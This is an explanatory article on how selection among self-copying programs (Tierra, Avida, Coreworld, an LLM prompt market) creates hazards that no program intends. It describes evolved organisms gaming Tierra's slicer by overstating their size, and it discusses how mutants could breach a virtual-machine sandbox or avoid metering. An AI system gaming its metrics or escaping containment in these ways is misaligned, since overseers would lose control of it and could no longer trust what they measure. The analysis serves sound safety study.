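# How selection among self-copying programs creates hazards that no single program intends

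## How a population of programs can change without any program intending it

Evolution by natural selection is a change in the make-up of a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Darwin described it in plants and animals, but it can also occur among computer programs. Researchers have built systems to observe this, including Tierra (around 1990) and Avida (from 1993). The programs in these systems, called digital organisms, produce copies with occasional errors, and the copies compete for memory or processor time. The International Society for Artificial Life, in its overview of the field, holds that these systems are instances of evolution with their own rules and constraints, not simulations of it, just as evolution in plants is not a simulation of evolution in animals.

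Since 2023 the same idea has appeared in arguments about AI safety. Developers and users copy AI systems, alter the copies, keep some and drop others. If the variants that spread fastest are also worse for people, the systems in use can get worse overall, even though no person or system intended it. Writers disagree about how far this applies to present AI. Some describe a breeder scenario, in which humans decide which variants get copied. Others warn of an ecosystem scenario, in which variants copy themselves and compete outside human control. Both scenarios rely on the same mechanism, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

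### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection*. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) thinks Lewontin's summary of the theory may be the most commonly cited one, as he writes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*.

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
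2. Differential reproduction: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The population will change as long as all three of Lewontin's conditions hold. None of them requires a mind. Lewontin didn't specify how traits are inherited, so genes, culture or file copying would all work. He also didn't specify why one type reproduces more than another. Competition for scarce resources isn't necessary either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster.

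Selection can happen without a mind, as a chemical experiment shows. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, and the enzyme copied some of them faster than the original. The original RNA and one mutant both doubled every minute under normal conditions, but when a chemical that interferes with copying was present, the original doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant, which was resistant, every 2.0 minutes. If the two started in equal numbers with the chemical present, the mutant would outnumber the original by more than a thousand to one after about 41 minutes.

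Lewontin called the three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient" in a 1985 restatement, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. A program can copy itself and still not meet them, and so fail to evolve, if almost every error ruins the copy. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) tested self-copying programs that they had found among random sequences of instructions, and about 3% barely improved over 1,000 generations. The paper also mentions ordinary computer viruses, which copy themselves but do not seem able to evolve. Software that gets copied is therefore not necessarily under selection in any interesting sense.

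### Consciousness, intention and representation

Saying that a program "does not know what it is doing" can mean at least three things. It may mean that the program lacks consciousness and so experiences nothing. It may mean that the program has no intention, in the sense of a state that steers its behaviour towards the outcome. Or it may mean that the program has no representation of the outcome, such as a variable, sentence or pattern of activity that carries information about it.

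Representing an outcome, aiming at it and being conscious are different things. A weather model represents tomorrow's storm but does not aim at it. A chess program represents future positions and aims at a win, but few people think it is conscious. In Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", herders who share a pasture each add cattle until the grass is gone. They consciously intend to enlarge their own herds and may well foresee the bare pasture, but none of them intends it. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, show the same pattern in plants that grow wastefully tall to shade one another and in bacteria that live off their neighbours' cooperation, though these organisms presumably have no foresight.

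Selection needs none of the three because fitness is measured by counting descendants. Frank (2012) points out in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that nature does not "know" any fitness values. Some variants leave more descendants in a given environment, their proportions in the population change, and an observer can calculate their fitness afterwards. Information about what succeeds builds up in the population, whether or not any member holds it.

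An experiment from October 2026 shows this in complex AI systems. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set populations of twenty agents to solve arithmetic problems. Every agent ran on the same large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before its task. When agents went bankrupt, new agents with altered copies of profitable agents' prompts replaced them. The experimenters never told the agents how the market paid, and gave them no feedback and no memory from round to round. The populations still adapted to their markets. Late prompts in a market that charged for length included orders such as "Do not write a single word", but did not mention the charge that made those orders profitable. The model can represent an arithmetic problem, and perhaps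 it can form intentions in other settings, but here it had no information from which to represent the market's rules or form an intention about the market. This result does not depend on whether the model is conscious.

### What a population-level hazard is

A population-level hazard is a harmful change in how a population of programs behaves, caused by selection rather than by the aim of any one program.

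A single misaligned system behaves differently from how its developers or users want, for instance because training gave it the wrong goal. A good enough test of that system could find the fault, and switching the system off would end it. In a population-level hazard, each program may behave exactly as its ancestors did fifty generations earlier, and only the numbers of each kind have changed. Switching off one program achieves little, because the conditions that multiplied its kind are still in place. The two problems can also occur together, since selection may spread a variant that is itself misaligned.

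The other is a crash among interacting programs that do not evolve. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) reports that later studies concluded high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. Such feedback needs only programs that react to one another, and no program has to leave more copies than its rivals. A rough test is to ask whether the harm would still occur if the mix of programs stayed fixed. It would in a feedback crash, but not in a population-level hazard, where the change in the mix causes the harm.

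Hammond and colleagues likewise treat selection pressures and destabilising dynamics as separate risk factors. They add that competition alone is not selection, because competitive pressure can exist where nothing can adapt. However, their notion of selection pressure includes not only differential copying but also gradient descent, which adjusts one model's parameters step by step to reduce its error in training. Gradient descent changes a model without making some variants more numerous than others, so it is not selection in Lewontin's sense.

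### The Price equation

George Price was a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later took up evolutionary theory in London. Price (1970), in a short paper called *Selection and Covariance*, gave a general way to calculate how selection changes a population. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, slightly simplified, the full equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

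Here z is any measurable trait of a program, z̄ is its average over the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, w, is the number of copies a program leaves divided by the population average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive when programs with more of the trait leave more copies, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when there is no association. E means the population average, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a program and its copies. In words, the change in the average trait equals a part due to selection plus a part due to imperfect transmission.

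To derive the equation, let qᵢ be program i's share of the population. Its descendants make up a share qᵢwᵢ of the next generation and have the trait value zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The new average is therefore the sum of qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ), which is E(wz) + E(wΔz). Subtracting the old average leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Relative fitness averages 1 by construction, so E(z) equals E(w)E(z), and the first two terms become E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the covariance of w and z.

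Price's equation does not refer to genes, and Price applied it to students. If the chance of passing a course varies with IQ, and IQs stay the same during the course, the equation gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enrol and those who pass. Price's idea of selection is therefore broader than Lewontin's, which requires reproduction. Both ideas apply to programs that leave copies.

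Critics have called the equation empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to telling footballers that they win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that this is exactly what someone new to the game needs to learn, because the equation is meant to define selection, not predict its results. Frank concedes that the abstract equation contains too little information to follow a population through many rounds. Doing so also requires a rule for how copying rates change as the population changes.

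### A worked example: the takers

Suppose 100 programs share a computer, and 10 of them are "takers", which take more than their share of a common resource. This lets each taker leave, on average, 1.5 times as many copies as an ordinary program, but it slows copying for all programs. If p is the fraction of takers in the population, an ordinary program leaves an average of 1.1 × (1 − 0.5p) copies. All copies are exact, and each generation replaces the one before.

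In the first generation p is 0.1, so the common factor is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045. On average, the 90 ordinary programs leave 90 × 1.045 = 94.05 copies and the 10 takers leave 10 × 1.045 × 1.5 = 15.675. The total is 109.725, so the takers' share is 15.675 / 109.725, or 14.3%.

The Price equation gives the same answer. If z is 1 for a taker and 0 for any other program, the average of z is the takers' share. The average program leaves 1.09725 copies and a taker leaves 1.5675, so a taker's relative fitness is about 1.4286. The covariance of relative fitness and z is 0.1 × 1.4286 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.0429. Faithful copying makes the second term of the equation zero, so the share rises by 4.3 percentage points, from 10% to 14.3%. If one in ten of the takers' copies came out as an ordinary program instead, the second term would be 0.1 × 1.4286 × (−0.1) = −0.0143, and the share would reach only 12.9%.

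The ratio of takers to other programs grows by a factor of 1.5 every generation. It starts at 10 to 90, or 0.111, and after seven generations it is 0.111 × 1.5⁷, or about 1.90, which makes takers about 65% of the population. The population's size depends on the average number of copies per program, which is 1.1 × (1 − 0.5p) × (1 + 0.5p), or 1.1 × (1 − 0.25p²), where p is the takers' share. The population shrinks once p passes about 60%, because this average drops below 1.

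| Generation | Takers' share | Population | Average copies per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 100 | 1.097 |
| 1 | 14.3% | 110 | 1.094 |
| 2 | 20.0% | 120 | 1.089 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 131 | 1.080 |
| 4 | 36.0% | 141 | 1.064 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 150 | 1.042 |
| 6 | 55.9% | 157 | 1.014 |
| 7 | 65.5% | 159 | 0.982 |
| 8 | 74.0% | 156 | 0.949 |

At generation 7 the population has begun to shrink. By generation 13 it is smaller than at the start, and the decline approaches 17.5% a generation as takers become the whole population. Without takers, it would have grown by 10% each generation. But at generation 7 a taker still leaves 1.11 copies on average, against 0.74 for an ordinary program, so someone who counted only takers would see their number growing.

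The factor 1.1 × (1 − 0.5p) ruins the population, but it cancels out of the takers' share because it multiplies every program's copying rate equally. Selection depends on relative success, which this damage leaves unchanged.

*Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) uses population models to show that natural selection can drive a viable population extinct, contrary to Darwin's belief that it "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself". In one model, consumers that harvest a resource more intensively always out-reproduce the rest, until the resource falls below the density at which it can renew itself and both consumers and resource die out. The paper also proves that this can happen even when a variant's advantage doesn't depend on how common the variant is, despite a common impression otherwise. The more intensive harvesters' advantage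 is always 1.5 to 1, however common they are.

Living populations can change in a similar way. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* survives starvation by building fruiting bodies in which a minority of cells become spores. Some mutants sporulate poorly alone but produce more than their share of spores in mixed groups. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that such cheaters have spread rapidly in repeated laboratory experiments, and that some populations crashed or went extinct.

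This outcome is far from inevitable. Rankin and colleagues distinguish a collapsing tragedy, in which the shared resource vanishes, from a component tragedy, in which the group does worse but persists, and they expect the milder kind to be very common. They also list things that hold cheaters back, including punishment, diminishing returns from taking more, and interaction mainly among relatives. To see the effect of keeping relatives together, suppose the ten takers ran on one machine and the other 90 programs on another, and the takers slowed only their own machine. A taker would leave 1.1 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.825 copies and an ordinary program 1.1, so the takers' share would fall from 10% to 7.7% in one generation. Whether the same code becomes a hazard can therefore depend on which programs share a machine.

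### Imposed and emergent fitness

The takers' fitness was emergent, meaning that the number of copies they left depended on competition in their environment rather than on a score someone gave them. Fitness is imposed when a human designer sets a score that determines which programs get copied, as when an engineer runs an evolutionary algorithm that tests candidate programs on a scheduling problem and copies the best ones. The International Society for Artificial Life calls emergent fitness implicit and imposed fitness explicit, and compares the explicit kind to breeding dogs for fur colour.

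Real systems often mix them. In Avida, a program that copies itself faster leaves more offspring without anyone rewarding it, but experimenters can also reward programs for performing logic operations. The arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues is also a borderline case. They present its selection as emerging from market dynamics, and nobody in it scored prompts for quality. But they wrote the rule that parents come from the five most profitable survivors, and they acknowledge that the design resembles an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. By the definitions above, it is closer to imposed fitness, although its designers scored profit and other traits changed too.

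### Mutation, recombination, drift and correlated traits

A mutation is a heritable change that arises in copying. In Avida, mutations come from random errors, at a rate the experimenter chooses, and from quirks in a program's own copying routine, which may repeat or skip instructions. In the arithmetic market, a language model produced the mutations by rewriting a parent's prompt "with variation", without any information about what the market paid for.

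Recombination makes a new variant from parts of two or more existing ones. A genetic algorithm might join the first half of one program to the second half of another. Hammond and colleagues observe that the software components of AI agents can be "re-combined almost arbitrarily", so a developer could give a new agent one predecessor's prompt and another's tools.

Drift is change in a population that comes from luck in which variants leave copies, rather than from differences in their fitness. In a control condition, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two of the twenty agents at random each round and copied randomly chosen parents. After 25 rounds, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages remained. Without the control, an observer might have attributed this loss to selection.

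Selection on one trait also changes traits correlated with it. One of the arithmetic markets charged agents for every token they wrote (a token is a word or a piece of one) and paid the same for wrong answers as for right ones. Average token use fell from 309 to 160 per problem, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Agents that wrote less also tended to get fewer sums right, with a correlation of 0.82 across the experiment's 1,751 agents.

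## Tierra and the first evolved parasites, 1984 to 1998

The takers' advantage in the worked example was written in, but similar advantages arose without anyone writing them in Tierra, a system that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote a single program that only copied itself, put it in a computer's memory, and let copying errors accumulate. Programs that used other programs' code to copy themselves usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Several features of Tierra address problems in two earlier systems, the game Core War and the simulator Coreworld.

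### Core War and Coreworld

A. K. Dewdney introduced Core War in *Scientific American* in 1984. Players write short programs in a simple machine language, Redcode, and run them in a shared block of memory, the core. A program wins by forcing its opponent to execute an illegal instruction. According to Adami's *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, the best strategy turned out to be writing programs that copy themselves. These programs did not evolve, because the game had no copying errors for selection to work on.

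Steen Rasmussen and three colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark added copying errors in a simulator they named VENUS, now better known as Coreworld (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989, *Core-Evolution*). Its core is a ring of 3,584 addresses, each holding one of ten Redcode instructions. Pointers mark the instructions that will run next, and up to 220 can be active at once. The copying instruction, MOV, sometimes writes a random instruction instead of the right one, and new pointers appear at random places.

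Adami explains that populations of self-copying programs died quickly there because programs overwrote their neighbours' unprotected memory while copying themselves. Rasmussen and colleagues put more emphasis on how easily the programs broke. They seeded the core with a self-copier only eight instructions long. It could no longer copy itself if any instruction changed or a stray pointer entered it. Programs that people had written for Core War tournaments died out too. Many damaged copiers became loops that wrote the same instruction over more and more of the core.

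The core did not always become inactive after that. In one run, MOV and SPL instructions filled more than a third of the core after about 100,000 updates. MOV copied both kinds of instruction, and SPL, which creates an extra pointer, kept them running. The mixture was very stable because replacing any one instruction made little difference. But it spread without making a true copy of itself, so it had little of the heredity that Lewontin's conditions require. The system stopped producing anything new after three large changes of state.

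Other runs collapsed. One ended with 1,323 copies of an addition instruction, 15 SPL instructions and only 78 active pointers. Rasmussen and colleagues associate such collapses with the near-extinction of MOV, the instruction that all copying in the core depends on. As with the takers, the instructions that spread fastest destroyed the copying process they relied on. Coreworld had no clear lineages, though, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to selection.

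### How Tierra works

Ray, then at the University of Delaware, wanted programs that could survive both their neighbours and their own mutations. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes the result, Tierra, which is a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). Its memory, the "soup", usually holds 60,000 instructions. Each digital organism occupies a block of the soup and has its own virtual processor, with a few registers that each hold one number and an instruction pointer that marks the instruction to run next.

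**The instruction set.** Random changes to ordinary machine code almost always break it. Redcode has ten instructions, but most of them carry numbers, such as the address of the data they act on. Counting every combination of instruction and numbers, Ray put the true size of the set at about 10¹¹. Tierra's language has 32 instructions, none of which carries a number. Each instruction takes five bits, and all 32 combinations of five bits are legal, so flipping any bit produces another legal instruction. A program has to build the number 4, for example, by setting a register to 1 and doubling it twice.

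Most machine code jumps to a numbered address, which becomes wrong as soon as the code moves. Ray borrowed an alternative from proteins, which bind to each other by matching shapes. Tierra has two instructions that do nothing, written 0 and 1, and rows of them serve as markers called templates. When a jump instruction is followed by 0 0 0 1, the machine searches in both directions for the nearest complementary row, 1 1 1 0, and continues execution just after it. The search covers a limited distance but can continue past the edge of the organism.

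Tierra's write protection lets an organism write only in its own block of memory and in one other block that it reserves for a daughter, so neighbours cannot overwrite each other as they did in Coreworld. Ray compared this protection to a semi-permeable cell membrane, because any organism can still read and run another's code.

The slicer, a circular queue, gives each organism a short turn on the real processor. Ray could give every organism the same number of instructions per turn, which favours short programs because they need fewer turns to copy themselves. He could also make turns proportional to an organism's size, so that the queue favoured neither short nor long programs.

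When the soup is about 80% full, the reaper starts killing organisms from the top of a second queue. New organisms join at the bottom, so the chance of death generally rises with age. An organism moves up the queue when one of its instructions causes an error, and it can move down by successfully executing either of two difficult instructions. The reaper takes away a dead organism's processor and its protected memory, but leaves its code in the soup.

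Mutations in Tierra come from three sources. Bits flip at random anywhere in the soup, about once for every 10,000 instructions executed. Bits also flip during copying, about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3% to 8% of the daughters of an 80-instruction program contain a copying error. Instructions also occasionally misfire, for example by adding two to a register instead of one. Once parasites are common, evolution continues even without these three sources, because parasites copy inaccurately and move pieces of code between organisms, which is an unplanned form of recombination.

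Tierra does not score its programs, so fitness is emergent. However, Ray's choice of how long each program runs per turn determines whether selection favours small programs.

### How a parasite copies itself

Ray wrote the first organism, the ancestor, to debug the simulator and did not design it to evolve. The ancestor is 80 instructions long, and 48 are the 0s and 1s that make up markers. It finds the marker at its beginning, 1 1 1 1, and the one at its end, 1 1 1 0, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then reserves a block of that length and calls its copying routine, which starts at the marker 1 1 0 0. The routine copies the organism one instruction at a time, and a final instruction gives the daughter its own processor. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions, and each later one takes 813. A single ancestor and its descendants fill the soup with about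 375 organisms after 400,000 instructions.

One flipped bit in this program can start a lineage of parasites. Instruction 42, counting from zero, is the third symbol in the marker of the copying routine. If it changes from 0 to 1, the marker becomes 1 1 1 0, which marks the end of the organism. The mutant then finds an end marker halfway through its code and calculates its length as 45. Its daughter receives only instructions 0 to 44, so it has no copying routine.

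Such a daughter cannot copy itself alone. Among ancestors it can, as the annotated code in Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* makes it possible to follow:

1. The parasite finds its own two markers and subtracts the addresses. Its registers now hold its starting address and its length, 45.
2. It reserves 45 instructions' worth of memory for a daughter, and another register receives the address of that block.
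3. It calls the copying routine, so the machine searches for the marker 1 1 0 0. The parasite does not have that marker. If a host has one within the search limit, usually 200 to 400 instructions away, the parasite's instruction pointer jumps into the host.
4. The host's copying routine runs on the parasite's processor. The routine copies from whatever address one register holds to whatever address another holds, as many times as a third specifies. All three registers hold the parasite's numbers, so the routine copies the parasite.
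5. When the count reaches zero, the routine returns control to the instruction after the call. The parasite releases its daughter and starts again.

The parasite harms its host only by competing for space and copying itself faster. The host loses no code or processor time. The copying loop takes ten steps per instruction, so a parasite 35 instructions shorter than its host saves about 350 steps. It needs roughly 460 steps for each copy after the first, compared with the host's 813, which is a large advantage when every organism gets equal turns.

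The parasite contains no code for parasitism. Apart from the one changed symbol, its instructions are the first 45 of the ancestor's, and it calls the copying routine exactly as the ancestor does. Unlike the ancestor's, its search for that routine ends inside another program. Its registers represent its own location and length and the place for its daughter, but nothing in it represents a host or the aim of exploiting one. Ray had set no such aim either. "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types," he told the University of Delaware's magazine, *Messenger*, in 1992.

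When parasites become too common, they run short of hosts. Most are then too far from a copying routine, so their calls fail, and the errors move them up the reaper's queue. The hosts recover and the cycle begins again, much like the cycles of predators and prey. The parasites lose their advantage before they destroy the hosts, which is why Ray could keep the two together indefinitely. The takers, by contrast, kept the same relative advantage however common they became.

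A parasite helped one community stay more diverse. Ray started a soup with hosts of 20 different sizes and no mutation, and only the eight smallest sizes were left after 30 million instructions. When he repeated this with one parasite added, 16 sizes remained, counting the parasite. He likened the parasite to a keystone species, whose presence keeps many others from disappearing. The result comes from a single comparison, but it is a reason not to assume that every exploitative variant harms the population as a whole.

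### Resistance, hyperparasites and cheats

Parasites changed which hosts did well, and the new hosts then changed which parasites did well. Ray's examples follow in the order he describes them.

| Form | Length in instructions | How it copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a host's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own routine, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
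| Parasite that overcomes resistance | 51 | Persists alongside resistant hosts |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | Runs its own routine and takes over the processors of parasites that call it |
| Cooperative hyperparasite | 61 | Needs a similar organism next to it in memory |
| Cheat | 27 | Captures instruction pointers that cooperators pass to each other |

To test resistance, Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two 79-instruction hosts. The parasite reproduced a little and soon died out, whereas among ancestral hosts it had settled into a lasting cycle. Ray did not determine how the resistance worked. In runs that evolved freely, 79-instruction hosts dominated for long periods while parasites kept appearing but failed to spread.

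That protection occasionally failed. One 51-instruction parasite could coexist with the resistant hosts. It descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin replacing one. Ray tested 14 other 51-instruction parasites against the same host, and none could invade. A defence that worked against nearly every variant in the soup could therefore still fail against a rare one, which selection would then multiply.

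Hyperparasites did more than resist parasites; they took over the parasites' processors. Ray's example differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions, and two changes in how it works make this possible. When its copying routine finishes, it jumps to the hyperparasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the caller. The hyperparasite also measures itself again after every copy, while the ancestor measures itself only once. A parasite that calls this routine gets one copy of itself, but its instruction pointer then stays in the hyperparasite's code. That code replaces the numbers in the parasite's registers with the hyperparasite's location and length, so the parasite's processor makes hyperparasites from then on.

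The parasite used only its host's code, but the hyperparasite takes processor time, which every program in Tierra needs to reproduce. Hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct. When run alone, a hyperparasite copies itself like any other organism, and a parasite fails to copy itself. A tester would therefore have to run each program with the right partner to see what it does in a mixed population.

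With the parasites gone, the soup consisted mostly of closely related hyperparasites, and cooperative forms took over. When the 61-instruction cooperator needs to measure itself again, it searches for a marker at its end instead of its beginning. The search finds the matching marker at the end of the preceding organism in memory. Execution jumps there and runs on into the cooperator's own beginning. This fails without a similar neighbour. Ray thought that cooperation evolved because it allowed smaller genomes. The cooperators were 24% shorter than the ancestor, partly because their markers had three symbols instead of four. Three symbols allow only eight markers, and relying on a neighbour let one marker serve two purposes.

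Cheats exploited this arrangement. A 27-instruction organism located between two cooperators intercepted the instruction pointer as it passed from one to the other. It put its own location and length into the cooperator's registers, then returned control at a point past the self-measurement, so the cooperator kept the false values and copied the cheat. Interaction among relatives can hold cheats back, as it did when the takers were alone on a machine. In Tierra, though, a cheat could still land next to a cooperator even when the population was closely related.

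The published record only partly shows how long all this took. The 1991 report combines observations from several runs and dates few of the steps, apart from the parasites' arrival in the first few million instructions. In the later text, Ray estimates that the whole arms race took about a billion instructions, which is about 17 hours at the speed he gives for his larger computers, a million instructions a minute.

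### When selection cost the population

Selection also favored organisms that exploited a weakness in the slicer. In one run of 15 billion instructions, Ray made turns proportional to each organism's size so that size would bring no advantage. An organism he examined at the end was 36 instructions long, but it doubled its measured length before requesting memory and so reserved space for 72 instructions for each daughter. The slicer counted reserved memory, so such organisms got twice the processor time their code warranted.

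The doubling alone would have made the copying loop run too long, since the loop counts down from the same number. The organism's loop compensated by subtracting two for every instruction it copied. It also copied three instructions on each pass, a step-saving technique that programmers call "unrolling the loop". Ray remarked that no human would have written it in this form, "unless perhaps very intoxicated". He had chosen reserved memory as a measure of size, and selection favoured organisms whose reserved memory overstated their size. They took more of the shared memory and processor time, though they had no representation of the slicer or of Ray's purpose in designing it.

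Two communities in Ray's size-neutral runs went extinct after their typical genome had grown from 400-odd instructions to between 700 and 1,400. The mutation rate per instruction stayed the same, so longer programs picked up more errors each time they were copied. At the usual rates, a program of 1,000 instructions would pick up between 0.4 and 1 copying error per daughter, compared with at most 0.08 for the ancestor. In one of these communities, the last few organisms still copying produced only sterile offspring.

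This resembles self-extinction through selection, but Ray's evidence for it is weaker than his evidence for parasitism. He did not show what advantage the larger organisms had, and he suggested only as a possibility that their genomes had "melted". Random change may also have contributed.

### The limits of Tierra's evolution

Every exploitative form in Tierra depended on a design decision by Ray. Parasites could exist because he let organisms execute each other's code but not overwrite it, and because searches for markers extended beyond the organism's own block of memory. They flourished when he gave every organism equal turns. If he had confined execution to each organism's own block, one flipped bit in a marker would have produced a short program that could not copy itself. Selection could produce parasites without intent, but only under rules that made parasitism possible and advantageous.

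Ray also found that the population often died out when there was one copying mutation for every one or two organisms. One mutation per four organisms gave the fastest improvement in copying speed, and one per eight or 16 gave the richest mix of parasites and hosts. Rasmussen's programs had fallen outside the narrow range in which evolution works well, since almost any change broke them. Ray succeeded with the first instruction set he tried and took this as a sign that it is "rather easy to create life", but he admitted that it also left him not knowing which features of the design were essential.

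Ray also supplied the ancestor, a program that already copied itself, so Tierra shows how copying programs can change but not how they could arise without a designer. He described an arms race without the repeated, controlled comparisons that could separate the effect of parasites from chance. His tests of particular pairs, such as the resistant host and the 45-instruction parasite, are firmer evidence than his account of the order in which forms appeared.

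Evolution in Tierra also levelled off. Under selection for small size, organisms shrank to between 22 and 30 instructions within as few as 300 million executed instructions. The smallest made its first copy in 146 steps, while the ancestor needed 5.75 times as many. Different runs stopped shrinking at 22, 27 or 30 instructions, even when Ray let them continue much longer. A run stuck at 30 could not reach 22 through small, useful changes. Ray (1995) argued in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* that complexity did not keep growing because, on one machine, a program of 20 to 60 instructions that copies itself quickly beats a more complex one that takes longer.

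### Ray's case for containment

Nobody depended on the organisms in Tierra, so their parasites harmed only other Tierran programs. Ray's most urgent reason for using a virtual machine was that evolution in the code of real computers might produce viruses or worms, which would be hard to eradicate because their code would keep changing. Ray argued that Tierran programs pose no more threat than a text file. A real processor cannot execute their instructions, and the Tierra software reads them only as data.

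He also thought that real machine code might be too brittle to support much evolution, which would make the danger small. This was a guess about existing machines, and it would not apply to hardware designed for evolvable code. Ray himself suggested that if evolved programs proved useful, it would be worth building the best Tierran instruction sets in silicon to run them faster. Organisms on such a computer would run directly on the processor instead of being data to it.

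In 1995, Ray proposed letting digital organisms evolve across the internet. He had come to think that a single machine was too uniform an environment to reward complexity. Thousands of volunteers would run Tierra in the background, donating their spare processor time. The available time would vary by place and hour, so selection would favour organisms that could detect spare capacity and move to it. Some might migrate around the planet each day to stay on the night side, where most users were asleep. Ray hoped for a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of animal life more than 500 million years ago. In *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (1995), he wrote that evolution in artificial media presumably had the potential to lead eventually to intelligent beings.

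Ray's *Containment* (1995) extended the earlier safety argument. The organisms would move only between copies of the Tierra software, which would not itself evolve. They would have no direct access to the network, because the software would interpret each request to communicate and pass the message on. Ray compared the software to a mail program, in which people write whatever they like, sometimes maliciously, but their messages cross the network as harmless data.

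The *Network Tierra FAQ* explains that when an organism requested a network address, Ray's software replaced it with the closest match among the participating machines, so that no request could reach any other machine. Organisms could not reach the disk or any memory outside the soup. The Tierra software did not copy itself and spread only when someone chose to install it.

Network traffic was a separate problem, since even harmless data can clog a network. Ray planned hard limits on how much each organism could send. If the limits were not enough, he would charge organisms for network access so that they would evolve to use the network less. Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, an outside security expert known for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the project.

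Ray's argument is convincing about the danger of an evolved program running directly on someone's computer, but it relies on the Tierra software having no flaw that an organism's instructions could reach. If a mutant triggered such a flaw by chance and left more copies as a result, selection would spread it, as it spread the organisms that reserved too much memory. A charge for network access carries a similar risk, because it favours organisms that are charged less, whether they send less or avoid being metered.

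The plan also included a stage at which the virtual machine would no longer contain the programs. Ray expected biologists to explore the reserve, capture promising organisms and breed them into useful software. Before release, the breeders would "neuter" the programs to stop them reproducing, and customers would run them without mutation. The programs might also be translated into code that runs directly on ordinary computers. Ray was in effect proposing an ecosystem scenario inside the reserve and a breeder scenario outside it. Safety outside would depend on people disabling reproduction in code they had not written and might not fully understand.

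Ray and Hart (1999), in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, describe what evolved in experiments on the network version, starting from a seed organism that grew to ten "cells", each a separate thread of execution. Two cells handled reproduction and eight gathered information from the surroundings. This division of labour was already in the seed, so it did not evolve on the network.

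## Controlled experiments in Avida, 1993 to 2018

Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) built Avida in 1993, modeling it on Tierra. Avida makes it easy to run the repeated comparisons that Ray's work largely lacked. An experimenter can start 50 identical populations under one set of rules and 50 more under another, then count how often an ability evolves in each group. Adami says the designers wanted to study one aspect of living systems at a time and turn off the rest.

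### How Avida works

Each organism in Avida has its own virtual processor and private memory. Its genome is a ring of instructions, usually drawn from a set of 26, and its jump instructions find their targets by matching patterns, as in Tierra. Organisms in Tierra share one memory and can run each other's code, but an organism in the standard version of Avida runs only its own. Parasites like Tierra's therefore cannot arise in standard Avida, and organisms affect one another almost entirely by competing for space and processor time.

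Each cell of Avida's grid holds at most one organism. When an organism finishes copying itself, its daughter goes into a nearby cell or a random one, depending on the settings, and any organism already in that cell dies. Avida needs no reaper queue, because every birth in a full grid causes a death. Any organism may die at any moment, so those that copy themselves quickly have an advantage.

The experimenter also sets the mutation rate. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues made the copying instruction fail once in 400 times on average, and added or removed a single instruction in about one copy in ten. Their ancestor, a hand-written program of 50 instructions, therefore passed on an average of 0.225 mutations per copy. Most Avida experiments start from a hand-written ancestor, although self-copying programs can also arise in Avida by chance.

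Organisms receive processor time in proportion to their length, so that long programs are not at a disadvantage. They can multiply this share by performing logic functions. An organism reads in 32-bit numbers, combines them bit by bit and writes out the result. If all 32 bits are right, the software speeds up the organism, though only once for each function in its lifetime. The only logic instruction is NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. A program has to build every other function out of NANDs, and Lenski and colleagues doubled the reward for each additional NAND a function requires.

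| NAND operations needed | Functions | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT, NAND | 2 |
| 2 | AND, OR-NOT | 4 |
| 3 | OR, AND-NOT | 8 |
| 4 | NOR, XOR | 16 |
| 5 | EQU | 32 |

EQU, short for "equals", gives 1 wherever the two inputs have the same digit and 0 elsewhere. The rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine functions gets about 34 million (2²⁵) times as much processor time as an equally long organism that performs none.

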